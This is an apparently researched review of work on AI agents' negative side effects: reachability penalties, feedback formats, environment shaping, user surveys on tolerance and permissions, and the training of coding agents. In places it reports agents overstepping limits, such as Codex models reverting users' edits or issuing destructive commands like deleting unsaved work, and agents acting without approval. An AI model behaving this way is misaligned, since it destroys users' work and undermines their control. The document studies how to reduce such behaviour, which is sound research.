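An agent that plans only for its own future tasks cleans the kitchen just well enough for itself, since it has no allergy, and puts the salt on the top shelf, which it can easily reach. These examples are simple, but they show a gap in the earlier penalties. A robot may be able to step over a box that blocks a wheelchair, so preserving the robot's options would not help the person in the wheelchair.

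In the cookie task, the agent switches on an oven it doesn't need, because the average form of F rewards it for improving things as well as for not spoiling them. Another test uses a world of tools and workshops, where the first agent has to return the only key to a factory so that the second can use it. With α₂ at zero, the first agent keeps the key. With a small positive α₂, it returns the key while losing little or no reward. As α₂ increases further, it starts hauling materials for the second agent, and eventually the two agents' average reward falls.

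#### How much to care, and about whom

The coefficient α₂ is in effect a penalty weight, and someone has to set it. In one test, the agent must leave a key in one of three places, and each of five other people is equally likely to need it next. Two of the five can get into the nearest room, four can get into the second room, and all five can use the distant common area. A place is worth α₂ times the share of people who can reach it, so choosing the second room over the nearest is worth 0.4 steps when α₂ is 1 and 2 steps when it is 5. The agent chose the nearest room when α₂ was 1, the second room when it was 5, and the common area when it was 25.

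Choosing coefficients takes more care when each person has a separate one. Suppose the second agent loses 20 whenever someone walks through its garden, which lies on everyone's shortest path, and the first agent would lose 50 by building a fence. With a coefficient of 1 for the garden's owner, the first agent walks round but builds no fence, because stopping the third agent from walking through is worth only 20. With a coefficient of 10, stopping the third agent is worth 200, so the first agent builds the fence. The owner then gains partly at the expense of the third agent, which had no say and must also take the long way.

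The form of F matters just as much. In one test, six agents like to play with the same doll, and the first has to decide where to leave it. With the average form, it leaves the doll near the majority, and with the worst-case form, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. With the form that counts only losses, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would hurt the sixth agent. If it considers only its own future tasks, it leaves the doll by its own door. Experiments cannot show which of these is right, because they reflect different ideas of fairness.

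#### What the agent must know

This method addresses the sixth assumption, that one user speaks for everyone, more directly than any of the penalties above, but it requires information about what everyone wants. In most of the tests, the experimenters gave the agent the next person's exact returns, and in the doll test they gave it a short list of possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong list can make the agent fail to accommodate people or even harm them. They also point out that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, with no obvious way to convert between them.

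The other agents in these tests follow fixed habits and start only after the first agent has finished. An agent that expects a bad result for others when its task ends may also avoid ending it, because the penalty comes only on the last step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the average form if there is no discount, every step has a negative reward and some policy is sure to finish. The proof would not cover a robot rewarded for each minute of useful work. The form that counts only losses has another weakness, which is that it uses the starting state as its baseline. This was harmless in rooms where nothing else moved, but it would probably bring back the sushi problem in a room where other people were active at the same time.

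#### Effects on what people know

An agent can also leave people worse off by changing what they know or believe. In these tests, the next person's return depends on where things actually are, so moving a key to the common area counts as helping even if nobody knows the agent moved it. Real people might search the old place first and would have good reason to object.

A false belief can be worse than no belief. Suppose the agent wipes the kitchen after cooking with peanuts but doesn't disinfect it. A cook with a peanut allergy might have been careful in a dirty kitchen, but this one looks clean, so they trust it. A penalty on the physical state would count the traces of peanut, which were there before the wiping too, but not the false impression that the wiping created. To count that impression, the agent would need a model of what each person has seen, what they conclude from it, and what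 they want. None of the tests above scores beliefs.

### Larger models

No published experiment seems to have trained a large language model with relative reachability, AUP or the future-task reward. Some recent work on such penalties is still very small in scale. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ(1 − Φ) from the reward for each action, where λ is the penalty weight and Φ is an estimate of how reversible the action is, but it stores Φ in a table, as the early grid-world experiments did. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly looked at the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), for instance, counts unauthorised changes in simulated office work but does not penalise the models for them.

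The closest thing in training is a penalty on a list of forbidden actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with a program that checks each action against rules such as not deleting files destructively. For a 4-billion-parameter model working in a command line, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was about 10%, against 12% without the penalty, a difference well within the noise. The model issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of 4, so it had not become passive. When Li and Shi removed the task reward but kept the penalty, success dropped to zero in every run, the same standstill that heavy penalty weights produced in SafeLife.

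On a command line, where the worst actions are few and easy to recognise, a list of forbidden actions is probably better than a general penalty.

Overman and Bayati's method is closer to AUP. They apply their penalty, whose weight varies, while a language model chooses its actions, without retraining the model. One test used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which offer about five options at each turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how much each option would help it in the game, and five overseers using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the options for things like harm and honesty. In one game, with a target violation rate of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

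The test made it easier for the penalty to work, though. These games have no option to do nothing, so Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations as the baseline. Sonnet 4.5 supplied the violation counts, which were later used to measure how often the agent had misbehaved. A high penalty weight therefore pushed the agent towards the options that would score best. An agent working in someone's files would not have these counts.

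Overman and Bayati also compared the moving weight with ordinary AUP in a grid world where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The auxiliary rewards covered each of the eight species, so the designers had already told the agent what to protect. Over 70 steps in summer, the harm score was 88 for AUP with a fixed weight and 61 for the moving weight. In winter, it was 19 for AUP and 55 for the moving weight, but the agent with the moving weight visited 36 squares and the AUP agent visited 19. Overman and Bayati call the winter result the correct trade-off, because there were fewer animals on each square and the agent explored more. Someone who cared about the animals might well prefer the agent that explored less and did less harm.

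## Simulation experiments with an artificial user

In most experiments with agents that request feedback about side effects, a program takes the place of the human user. The experimenters give this artificial user the true penalty for every action, and it provides feedback whenever the agent requests it. It can answer thousands of requests in a row, so researchers can compare feedback formats fairly and cheaply. The results show roughly the most that an agent could learn from a person.

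### Turning answers into penalties

Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) compared several feedback formats. In all but one, the agent records a fixed penalty for whatever the user rejects. In the experiments, this penalty was 10, the same as for a severe side effect.

| Format | What the user does | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Gives the penalty for an action that the agent picks at random | That penalty |
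| Strict approval | Rejects a randomly picked action if it has any side effect | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved |
| Lenient approval | Rejects a randomly picked action only if its side effect is severe | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved |
| Corrections | Watches the agent work, stops it before a harmful action and names a better one | 10 for every action in that state except the better one; 0 for any action the user lets pass |
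| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task a few times | 10 where the agent would have acted differently, 0 where it would have done the same |

A random forest, a statistical model that averages the outputs of many decision trees, then predicts the remaining penalties. The agent uses these predictions to plan within its slack.

The simpler formats lose information. Suppose a robot has to push its box over either three cells of floor where the damage is mild (a penalty of 5 each) or two cells where it is severe (10 each). The true totals are 15 and 20, so the mild route is better. After strict approval, the robot counts every harmful cell as 10, gets totals of 30 and 20, and picks the severe route. After lenient approval, it gets totals of 0 and 20 and picks the mild route. But if there were also a clean detour, the robot trained with lenient approval would have no reason to prefer it to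 the mild route.

### Box-pushing and driving

The box-pushing world has 15 by 15 cells and three kinds of floor. Pushing the box causes severe damage on one kind, mild damage on another and none on the third. The driving world is the same size. A fast move costs 1 and a slow move costs 2. Driving fast through a puddle brings a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. Saisubramanian and colleagues used five layouts of each world and averaged the results over 100 trials.

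Corrections needed the fewest answers, because each one includes the action the agent should take instead. Exact penalties and strict approval also reduced side effects a lot after 500 answers. The experiments used up to 7,000 answers. At five seconds per answer, a person would need about 40 minutes to give 500 answers and nearly ten hours to give 7,000.

Lenient approval did worse, and asking more questions could not fix this, because the user approves every action with a mild side effect and the agent keeps recording a penalty of 0 for each such action.

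A larger budget for demonstrations did not always reduce side effects. The agent learns nothing about states that the demonstrator never enters, and it sees few examples of harmful actions. It also treats any difference from the demonstration as harmful, although there may be several good ways to cross a room. Sometimes the demonstrated route took longer than the slack allowed, so the agent could not follow it. Demonstrations were still better than no feedback.

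When every route in the box-pushing world caused some damage, strict approval did worse than before, because the agent could not tell mild damage from severe. Demonstrations did about as well as the other formats here, perhaps because they now showed the least harmful route.

The agent can also learn without a user, by trying random actions in a simulator that returns the penalty for each one. Agents that took random actions 10%, 50% or 90% of the time all learned to avoid damage in a reasonable number of attempts. However, a designer has to write the penalties into the simulator, which again requires listing the side effects in advance.

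These worlds make learning easier than a real house would. In the main box-pushing tests, the random forest received only two facts, whether the agent was pushing the box and what kind of floor it was on, and these completely determine the penalty. The agent did worse when Saisubramanian and colleagues withheld information about the floor, or about puddles and pedestrians in the driving world.

The experiment also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the minimum needed to avoid all side effects. Damage tended to fall as the slack grew, while the time taken for the task hardly changed. Most owners would accept that trade-off, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when avoiding damage takes much more time and owners disagree about whether it is worth it.

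### Choosing when to ask and in which format

If corrections teach the most but approvals take the least effort, an agent could use both. Anand and Saisubramanian designed a method that chooses which situations to ask about and which format to use. It has a simple model of the user's effort, with two numbers for each format *f*. The first, ψ(f), is the chance that the user answers, and the second, C(f), is the cost of an answer in time or mental effort. The agent works in rounds:

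1. It groups states with similar features, such as all the cells with grass.
2. It picks states to ask about, taking more from groups where the last answers differed most from its predictions.
3. It chooses the format with the highest score and asks about the states it picked.
4. It updates its predictions if the user answers, and subtracts C(f) from its budget whether the user answers or not.

The agent finds where its predictions are wrong by comparing, for each state, the predicted and actual shares of actions that cause no damage, mild damage and severe damage. If it predicts that all four possible moves are safe but the user says one causes severe damage, the predicted shares are 100%, 0% and 0%, and the actual shares are 75%, 0% and 25%. However, if one of the four moves causes severe damage and the agent predicts that a different one does, the shares match and it detects no error.

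The score for each format is

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

V_f, which the paper calls information gain, is the gap between the user's answers and the agent's predictions after it last learned from format *f*. t is the round number, n_f is the number of answers the agent has received in that format, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first term favours formats that take the user little effort, are likely to get an answer and close the gap quickly. The second favours formats the agent has rarely used.

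Suppose that in round 10 an approval request has a 90% chance of an answer, a cost of 1 and a remaining gap of 0.5, so its first term is 1.8. A correction request has a 50% chance of an answer, a cost of 2 and a remaining gap of 0.2, so its first term is 1.25. If the user has already answered five approval requests and made one correction, the second terms are about 0.68 for approval and 1.52 for correction. The totals are 2.48 and 2.77, so the agent asks for a correction.

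#### Results with the artificial user

The method's original tests used four worlds:

- In a city, driving over grass is mild damage and driving over wet grass is severe.
- In a room of vases, breaking one on carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe.
- In a box-pushing world, pushing a bare box through a hazard zone does damage, but the robot can spend one step wrapping the box first.
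- In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road with ten cars, and being hit is severe. The feedback came from recordings of people's play and eye movements.

The 2026 version of the paper keeps only the first three. Anand and Saisubramanian compared their method with simpler ones, such as always using the lowest-cost format. They also compared it with a method from *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) that estimates how reliable the person's feedback is and chooses the format accordingly. Adaptive querying did about as much damage as the best alternative, or less. The table shows the average cost of completing the task (lower is better).

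| Agent | City | Vases | Box-pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive querying | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows every penalty | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

Compared with the agent that never asks, adaptive querying raised the cost by 79% in the city, 46% in the room of vases and 21% in the box-pushing world. These increases are hard to reconcile with Anand and Saisubramanian's claim that their method does not substantially affect performance on the task. In the city, its cost was also 13 higher than that of the agent that knows every penalty, which does the least damage, so some of its detours prevented no damage.

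Whether the other detours were worthwhile depends on the user's tolerance. This agent has no slack and instead adds the learned penalty to the task reward with equal weight, so it will take up to five extra steps to avoid one instance of mild damage, regardless of who owns the grass.

#### Trials with people

The 2026 version also adds trials with people. In a pilot, 12 people gave feedback to an agent in a grid world. Then 30 people taught a robot arm to carry a plush toy and a rigid box past other objects, some of them fragile. Each of the 30 taught the arm with each of four methods. The table gives the average penalty after teaching and participants' ratings of their workload (1 to 7) and the robot's competence (1 to 9).

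| Method | Penalty | Workload | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive querying | 3.83 | 2.34 | 7.04 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 2.64 | 6.68 |
| Adaptive querying, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 | 5.88 |
| Adaptive querying, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 | 5.88 |

Choosing both the states and the format clearly helped, since fixing either one more than doubled the penalty. The advantage over Ghosal and colleagues' method is much less certain, because the difference (1.17) is smaller than the standard error of the adaptive result alone (1.21). The workload scores don't show that adaptive querying saves effort, because the only significant difference was between random states and Ghosal and colleagues' method. Participants found approving actions significantly easier than giving demonstrations (2.11 against 2.62).

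These trials improve on using an artificial user, but they only partly test the fourth assumption, that users notice side effects and report them correctly. The experimenters decided which collisions were mild or severe and showed participants examples of safe and harmful movements. A dialog box prompted participants for each piece of feedback, so they didn't have to notice damage while doing something else. The experimenters measured the final penalty and participants' opinions, but not how many harmful actions participants approved. A paid session of about an hour also provides little evidence of whether people would keep answering for months.

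### Changing the room instead of the robot

The owner of the rug could also move it instead of changing the robot. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) presents an algorithm based on this idea, with an actor and a designer. The actor is the robot, which plans only for its task, and the designer is usually the user, who can rearrange the room. They share a map, and the actor shows the designer some sample runs.

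The designer works out how much damage the actor's route does and gives each possible change a score:

U(ω) = N(π, E) − N(π, E_ω) − C(ω)

N(π, E) is the penalty for side effects when the actor follows policy π in the current room E. E_ω is the room after change ω, and C(ω) is the cost of making that change. The score is the reduction in this penalty minus the cost of the change.

Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 5 for dirtying a rug of 20 cells. Covering the rug costs 0.2 per cell, or 4 in total, and removing it costs 0.4 per cell, or 8. Subtracting these costs from the avoided penalty gives a score of 1 for covering and −3 for removing, so the designer covers the rug. Covering a rug of 30 cells would cost 6, which is more than the penalty avoided in a single delivery. If the robot makes the same delivery twice, the cost per delivery falls to 3, and covering the rug is worthwhile again.

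The full procedure repeats this calculation:

1. The actor finds its best route in the original room and shows the designer some runs.
2. If the damage exceeds the designer's tolerance, the designer tentatively makes the change with the highest score.
3. The actor plans again. If it can no longer finish the task within its slack, the designer undoes the change.
4. The designer repeats steps 2 and 3 until the damage is within tolerance, no change is worth its cost, or there are no changes left to try. It then keeps the version of the room with the least damage.

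The result can never be worse than the original room, but it may still exceed the designer's tolerance. The robot must replan because some changes, such as blocking off part of the room, alter its route. Covering the rug leaves the route unchanged as long as the robot's model of the room has no information about rugs. Shaping therefore helps robots that cannot learn from feedback because they don't record the kind of floor. It also works when the rug runs from wall to wall and every route crosses it.

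#### The simulated comparison with feedback

In the simulated box-pushing room, the designer could choose from 24 changes, such as covering the rug or moving a vase to a corner. After watching at most five runs, the designer found a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. Shortlisting three dissimilar changes took less effort and worked about as well. An agent that received up to 500 pieces of feedback still caused damage.

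The conditions of this comparison strongly favoured shaping. The agent had no slack, so it ignored any feedback that would have lengthened its route. Its description of the world also left out the floor type, so it could not apply what it learned about one patch of rug to the next. In a simpler version without generalisation, the agent often replaced a rejected action with one that was just as bad. Feedback had worked well in the other box-pushing tests, where the agent had slack and information about the floor. The comparison therefore shows that shaping can work when the agent cannot learn, but not that it generally works better than feedback.

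The second test was a driving world of 25 by 15 cells with potholes. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives passengers a bumpy ride (a penalty of 2), and driving fast through a deep one may damage the car (a penalty of 5). The designer, here a roads authority, could lower speed limits at 0.5 per pothole or fill potholes at 2 each. With a slack of 25%, a designer who considered every change prevented all the damage after watching ten runs. A designer with a shortlist of four changes reduced the damage considerably but did not eliminate it.

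Shaping has its clearest advantage when many agents share a space, because a single change, such as filling a pothole, helps all of them at once. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested between 10 and 300 cars. With few cars, feedback sometimes did about as well as shaping, but each car had its own budget of 500 pieces of feedback, which comes to 150,000 for 300 cars.

In these experiments, the artificial user has a different role, as the designer. It can list every possible change, knows exactly how much effort each one takes, and measures damage and effort in the same units. Real owners might overlook a good option or lack the skill to carry it out, although surveys suggest that most are willing to try. A permanent change can also interfere with the robot's later tasks or inconvenience other people. For example, a lower speed limit slows down every driver, including those who don't mind the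 bumps.

### Where a real user would differ

The artificial user in the 2022 experiments is always available, sees each side effect as soon as it happens and never makes a mistake. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people are slow to respond and may give inaccurate feedback. Because the fourth assumption and the fifth, that users will keep giving feedback, are built into the experiments, the results cannot be evidence for either.

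The simulated user in Anand and Saisubramanian's experiments sometimes fails to answer and chooses partly at random, which makes it seem more human. But its random choices are only among safe actions, so it never recommends a harmful one. Its chance of answering also stays the same however many requests it gets. If that chance is 80%, 400 requests bring an average of 320 answers. If it started at 80% and fell by 1% of its current value with each request, they would bring only about 79.

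Side effects that the user misses matter most when the agent learns from corrections, the format that did best with the artificial user. The agent takes silence as approval and records a penalty of 0 for anything the user lets pass. Suppose an owner always objects when the robot leaves a smudge on the floor but notices only half of the deep scratches it makes behind the sofa. With a fixed penalty of 10, the robot learns an average penalty of 10 for smudges and 5 for scratches, so it will scratch the floor if it has to choose between the two. An unanswered approval request is safer in this respect, because the agent records nothing.

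#### Artificial users that make mistakes

Some researchers make the artificial user less reliable. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types of feedback in ten environments and added errors that mostly affected close decisions. They encourage studies with people to find out how large the simulated errors should be for each type.

Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when the robot misjudges the person's reliability. Their measure of reliability works like κ in inverse reward design, so a single wrong answer misleads the robot more when it assumes a higher value.

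In the simulations, overestimating κ, the reliability of the person's feedback, did far more harm than underestimating it, so the paper recommends a low value when the true one is unknown. A better option is to measure κ first by asking the person to give feedback according to a reward that the robot already knows. With 20 pieces of feedback, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true κ. The robot also learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations when the person was unreliable, and less when the person was reliable.

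This helps with slips, and Ghosal and colleagues found it also helps with many systematic biases. It can't help with damage the owner never sees. If none of the answers the robot receives are about the scratches behind the sofa, it can't learn about them from those answers, whatever the value of κ.

#### Checking the artificial user against people

The most direct remedy is to compare an artificial user with real ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) did this for ratings of an agent's behaviour and found only a small difference in performance between agents trained on simulated ratings and agents trained on ratings from eight people. But the people often gave different ratings to runs that had earned similar rewards. This suggests that they cared about things the reward left out, which are the things that matter most when studying side effects.

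*TellOnce* (2026) compared the corrections an artificial user gave to coding agents with 790 judgements by five researchers. The artificial user caught 95% of the cases in which the researchers wanted a correction, and 86% of its corrections were warranted. But its feedback expressed the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time. An agent trained on such feedback may stop at the right moment but still learn the wrong preference. For example, it may learn to keep off one rug when the owner minds dirt on all of them.

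## Surveys of what people say they would tolerate

Designers could make an artificial user more realistic if they knew which side effects real people mind, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. In 2021, researchers surveyed people about household robots and self-driving cars. More recent surveys cover software agents that spend money, send messages and delete files.

### The 2021 survey

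Environment shaping assumes that people want fewer side effects even when nobody is in danger, and that they are willing to change their surroundings to achieve this. To check these assumptions, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein recruited 500 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and screened them for English and familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 people over 30 to take the main survey, because earlier research had found that this age group was less likely to cheat. After discarding incomplete answers and those completed in under a minute, they had 180 valid responses for each of two products.

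One product was a household robot that sprays water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The other was a self-driving car that jolts its passengers by driving fast through potholes and braking hard at stop signs. The suggested remedies were a protective sheet for the robot's surroundings and a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed.

| Answer | Household robot | Self-driving car |
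|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 76.66% | 87.77% for bumps, 57.22% for hard braking |
| Mean tolerance score from 1 to 5, with 95% confidence interval | 3.06 ± 0.197 | 3.17 ± 0.166 |
| Gave a score of 3 or more | 66.11% | 75% |
| Trust in the system is unaffected | 52.22% | 50.55% |
| Trust may suffer if the side effects continue | 34.44% | 42.78% |
| Would install the remedy | 74.45% | 92.5% |
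| Would also pay for it | 64.39% of those willing to install it, at $10 | 62.04%, at $50 |

A second paper from 2021, *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* by Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, reports 183 respondents for each product. It almost certainly uses the same survey, because Saisubramanian's slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, describe a study with 183 valid responses that, like the first paper's, recruited 500 people on Mechanical Turk, invited 300 of them and asked about the same three side effects. The two papers are therefore one piece of evidence. The 300 people received both questionnaires, so many of them probably answered about both the robot and the car, and the two columns of the table are not independent samples.

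### How well the answers support the methods

The second paper concludes that the results support key assumptions of existing methods, which is fair for some of those assumptions. Most respondents would tolerate a mild side effect, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein conclude that people still want such effects reduced as much as possible. An agent that puts its task first and uses a limited slack to avoid damage is designed for users like these. According to Saisubramanian's slides, respondents were also generally willing to help the system by giving feedback, marking out safe areas or rearranging the room.

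The surveys give much less support to the assumption that users have similar tolerance. The confidence intervals imply that the tolerance scores had a standard deviation of about 1.35 for the robot and 1.14 for the car. If every score from 1 to 5 had been equally common, the standard deviation would have been 1.41, so opinions about water on the wall were spread almost evenly over the whole scale. Some of this spread may be noise, since careless clicking would produce a similar spread and people may use the scale differently. But the yes-or-no answers also show disagreement. About 57% would tolerate hard braking and 43% would not, so any single setting for the car's brakes would suit some passengers better than others.

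Tolerance also varied within the same person. If the same 180 people answered both questions about the car, at least 30% would accept the bumps but not the hard braking. A designer therefore can't sort customers into tolerant and intolerant groups and give each a single number for everything the car does.

The survey ran only once, so it could not directly test whether tolerance is stable, but the answers about trust suggest that it may not be. About a third of respondents said their trust in the robot might suffer if the side effects continued, and more than 40% said the same about the car. For these people, the hundredth splash on the wall may be worse than the first. A fixed penalty per splash is the same for both, while relative reachability penalizes each further piece of damage less.

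#### The missing rate of exchange

The questions about tolerance left out what people would have to give up to avoid the side effect. Someone who said they would tolerate a wet wall might not care about it, or might hate it but assume that the alternative was a dirty floor. To choose a penalty weight or a slack, a designer needs to know how much people would give up to keep the wall dry.

The questions about paying for a remedy come closer to this. Multiplying the percentages shows that about 48% of all respondents would pay $10 for the sheet, so the median respondent would pay slightly less than $10 to protect the wall. About 57% would pay $50 for the sensor, if that percentage also refers only to people who were willing to install it. However, each remedy had only one price, so the answers don't show how many people would pay $2 or $40. Some of those who refused to pay for the sheet may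 also have valued a dry wall at more than $10 but thought that the manufacturer should pay.

The survey also asked whether people would accept less efficient behaviour, such as a longer route. Saisubramanian reports that they generally would, especially in the car, because human drivers also take detours to avoid a bumpy road. This supports the idea of a slack, but its size depends on how much longer the route can be, and someone who agrees to "a longer route" may be thinking of one extra minute or of ten.

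A better survey would ask different respondents about different delays. It could ask some people whether the robot should spend one extra minute to keep the wall dry, and others whether it should spend five or twenty. The share who agreed to each delay would show how tolerance varies among respondents, and a manufacturer could use this to offer several settings or choose a sensible default.

#### Imagined damage

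All three side effects were mild and unlikely to be permanent. The share of people who said they would tolerate hard braking was 30 percentage points lower than the share who would tolerate a bumpy ride, so it would probably be far lower for a ruined carpet or a deleted photo album.

Respondents also had to imagine most of what they were judging. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein do not report how many of them owned a cleaning robot, and nobody could buy a fully self-driving car in 2021. Someone who says a wet wall is fine may come to mind it after wiping it every evening for a month, or may stop noticing it.

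The questions described each side effect, so respondents could not overlook any. The survey therefore provides no evidence for the assumption that users notice side effects and report them correctly, and it only weakly supports the assumption that they will keep giving feedback. People who answer online questionnaires for money are probably more willing than most to answer questions, and agreeing to give feedback is a much smaller commitment than giving the 500 answers that some simulations needed.

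The survey asked only about a household's own wall and a passenger's own comfort, so it did not test whether the user's preferences represent those of everyone affected.

### Which actions people want an agent to confirm

In more recent surveys, researchers have mostly asked which actions should require permission rather than how much damage people would accept, because a software agent can easily check with its user before it acts.

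*When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports on a survey of more than a thousand people in several regions of the world. When asked directly, about eight in ten preferred a system that asks before acting when the stakes are high, even if this made it slower. Examples included handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. Unlike the tolerance questions from 2021, this one included a drawback, although "slower" could mean seconds or days. Respondents also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo, and three-quarters of those who use AI daily at work considered automatic refunds for its financial mistakes very important.

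People gave similar answers when they had to set actual rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people who did not work in software write rules for an agent that would act for them during a simulated day. For each of four kinds of action, they chose whether the agent could always go ahead, had to ask first, or could never do it.

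| Kind of action | Participants who chose "ask", out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Spending money | 31 |
| Sending or publishing something | 31 |
| Deleting something | 29 |
| Reading private information | 23 |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Ten of the 16 "never" answers concerned private information, so participants were stricter about an agent reading their data than about it deleting their files. This is a problem for methods that penalize change, because reading a bank statement doesn't change it.

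These rules give little information about what participants would tolerate. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four kinds of action, so we can't tell from their rules which actions they mind most. Yan suggests that they may have wanted to decide each case themselves, or that the four categories were too broad for a firm rule. Someone might let an agent pay for a taxi they requested but not for a lounge pass. When the agent later asked participants about unrequested actions, they approved about two-thirds of them, so choosing "ask" didn't mean that they would refuse.

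#### Differences between tasks and people

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would hand over if an AI could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. In 16% of the ratings, people wanted the AI to do none of the task, and in 15% they wanted it to do all of it. The other ratings were spread fairly evenly between "a little", "a moderate amount" and "a lot".

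Answers varied considerably by area. On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), the mean was 2.40 for travel and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. People also disagreed within areas. For personal finance, 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount", so a single default for agents that handle money would be badly wrong for many users.

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. After Wheeler and colleagues accounted for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more delegation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to delegate slightly more of it. Experience may make people more tolerant, or tolerant people may try AI first. If experience is the cause, a survey of prospective users would underestimate how much they will allow later.

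Respondents who wanted the AI to do at least part of a task then described in their own words how it should do it. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override the AI's work. One such respondent wanted the AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

That is far below eight in ten. The surveys are not directly comparable, because the larger figure is for high-stakes settings and the smaller one covers everything from recipes to emotional support. Someone who doesn't mention approval may also take it for granted. Even so, the wording of the questions probably accounts for part of the difference. Few people will say they don't want an agent to consult them about their money, but many don't think of approval until somebody brings it up. A designer who relied only on the direct question would probably build an agent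 that asks too often.

#### People who already use agents

Developers have more experience with agents than most of the public, and their reported habits are also cautious. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* cites a May 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. Agent use had nearly doubled in a year to 59%, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to a system. These answers are self-reports, but they are more informative than predictions about a product people have never used.

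Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest* reports on surveys by Radial, a logistics company, in which 58% of consumers said they were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, but only 6% had done so. The surveys also found that 53% would require approval before any purchase. Most respondents were therefore guessing how they would feel about an agent's purchases.

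*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) combined interviews with a survey of software practitioners and found that permission decisions depend on the scope of an action, its risk, the task and the environment. Practitioners also cared whether they could undo the action, whether it matched what they wanted, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. This fits the 2021 results fairly well, since people seem not to mind small effects that they can reverse and seem to want a say in the rest.

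People want to approve some choices even when none of the options would do damage. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervising agents on websites were frustrated when the agent chose between several valid options without consulting them, even though it asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as placing an order. A penalty for changing the world would hardly help here, because ordering the wrong colour of mug changes the world about as much as ordering the right one. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that users differed in how proactive they wanted an agent to be. Some treated it as a partner to think with, while others only wanted it to carry out instructions.

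#### Other people, and later decisions

The later surveys offer little support for letting the user represent everyone affected. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much each task influenced the well-being of people the respondent cared about. Once they accounted for other factors, they found no clear relationship between the answer and how much of the task the respondent would delegate. The question covered good influences as well as bad ones, so the result doesn't prove that people ignore harm to others. But if effects on friends and family make so little difference, strangers can hardly rely on the user to protect them. Developers may not protect them either. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers at IBM, who put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider effects on society.

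People's later decisions may not match even their specific stated preferences. Before the simulated day, Yan asked all 113 participants how an agent should handle some of the actions that would come up. One group then had to approve or refuse every action themselves. For the actions they had been asked about, the outcome matched their earlier preference only about 75% of the time, even though a whole session averaged about 11 minutes.

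## Laboratory tests of language-model agents trained to avoid damage

A company that sells a software agent has to decide how carefully the agent should treat people's files before it knows who those people are. OpenAI has described its approach for its coding agent, Codex, in a series of system cards, the safety reports it releases with its models. A coding agent is a language model that edits a software project's files and runs commands on a computer. Its most obvious side effects come from destructive actions, which delete or overwrite data, often permanently.

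### Training with an artificial user's edits

Ordinary requests can lead to destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) gives the examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". An agent can carry out either request with one short command, which may also erase work the user has not yet saved to the project's history.

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox that cuts off network access and stops the agent from editing files outside the current project. This protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still damage the user's unsaved work on the project.

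OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. For example, if a user rewrites some comments while an agent is renaming a function in the same file, the agent may find text it did not write and restore the earlier version. To reduce this behavior, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits during training and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them.

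The artificial user here only makes edits, unlike those in the grid worlds, which judged or corrected the agent's actions. A program can compare the files before and after, so the reward does not have to depend on anyone noticing the damage.

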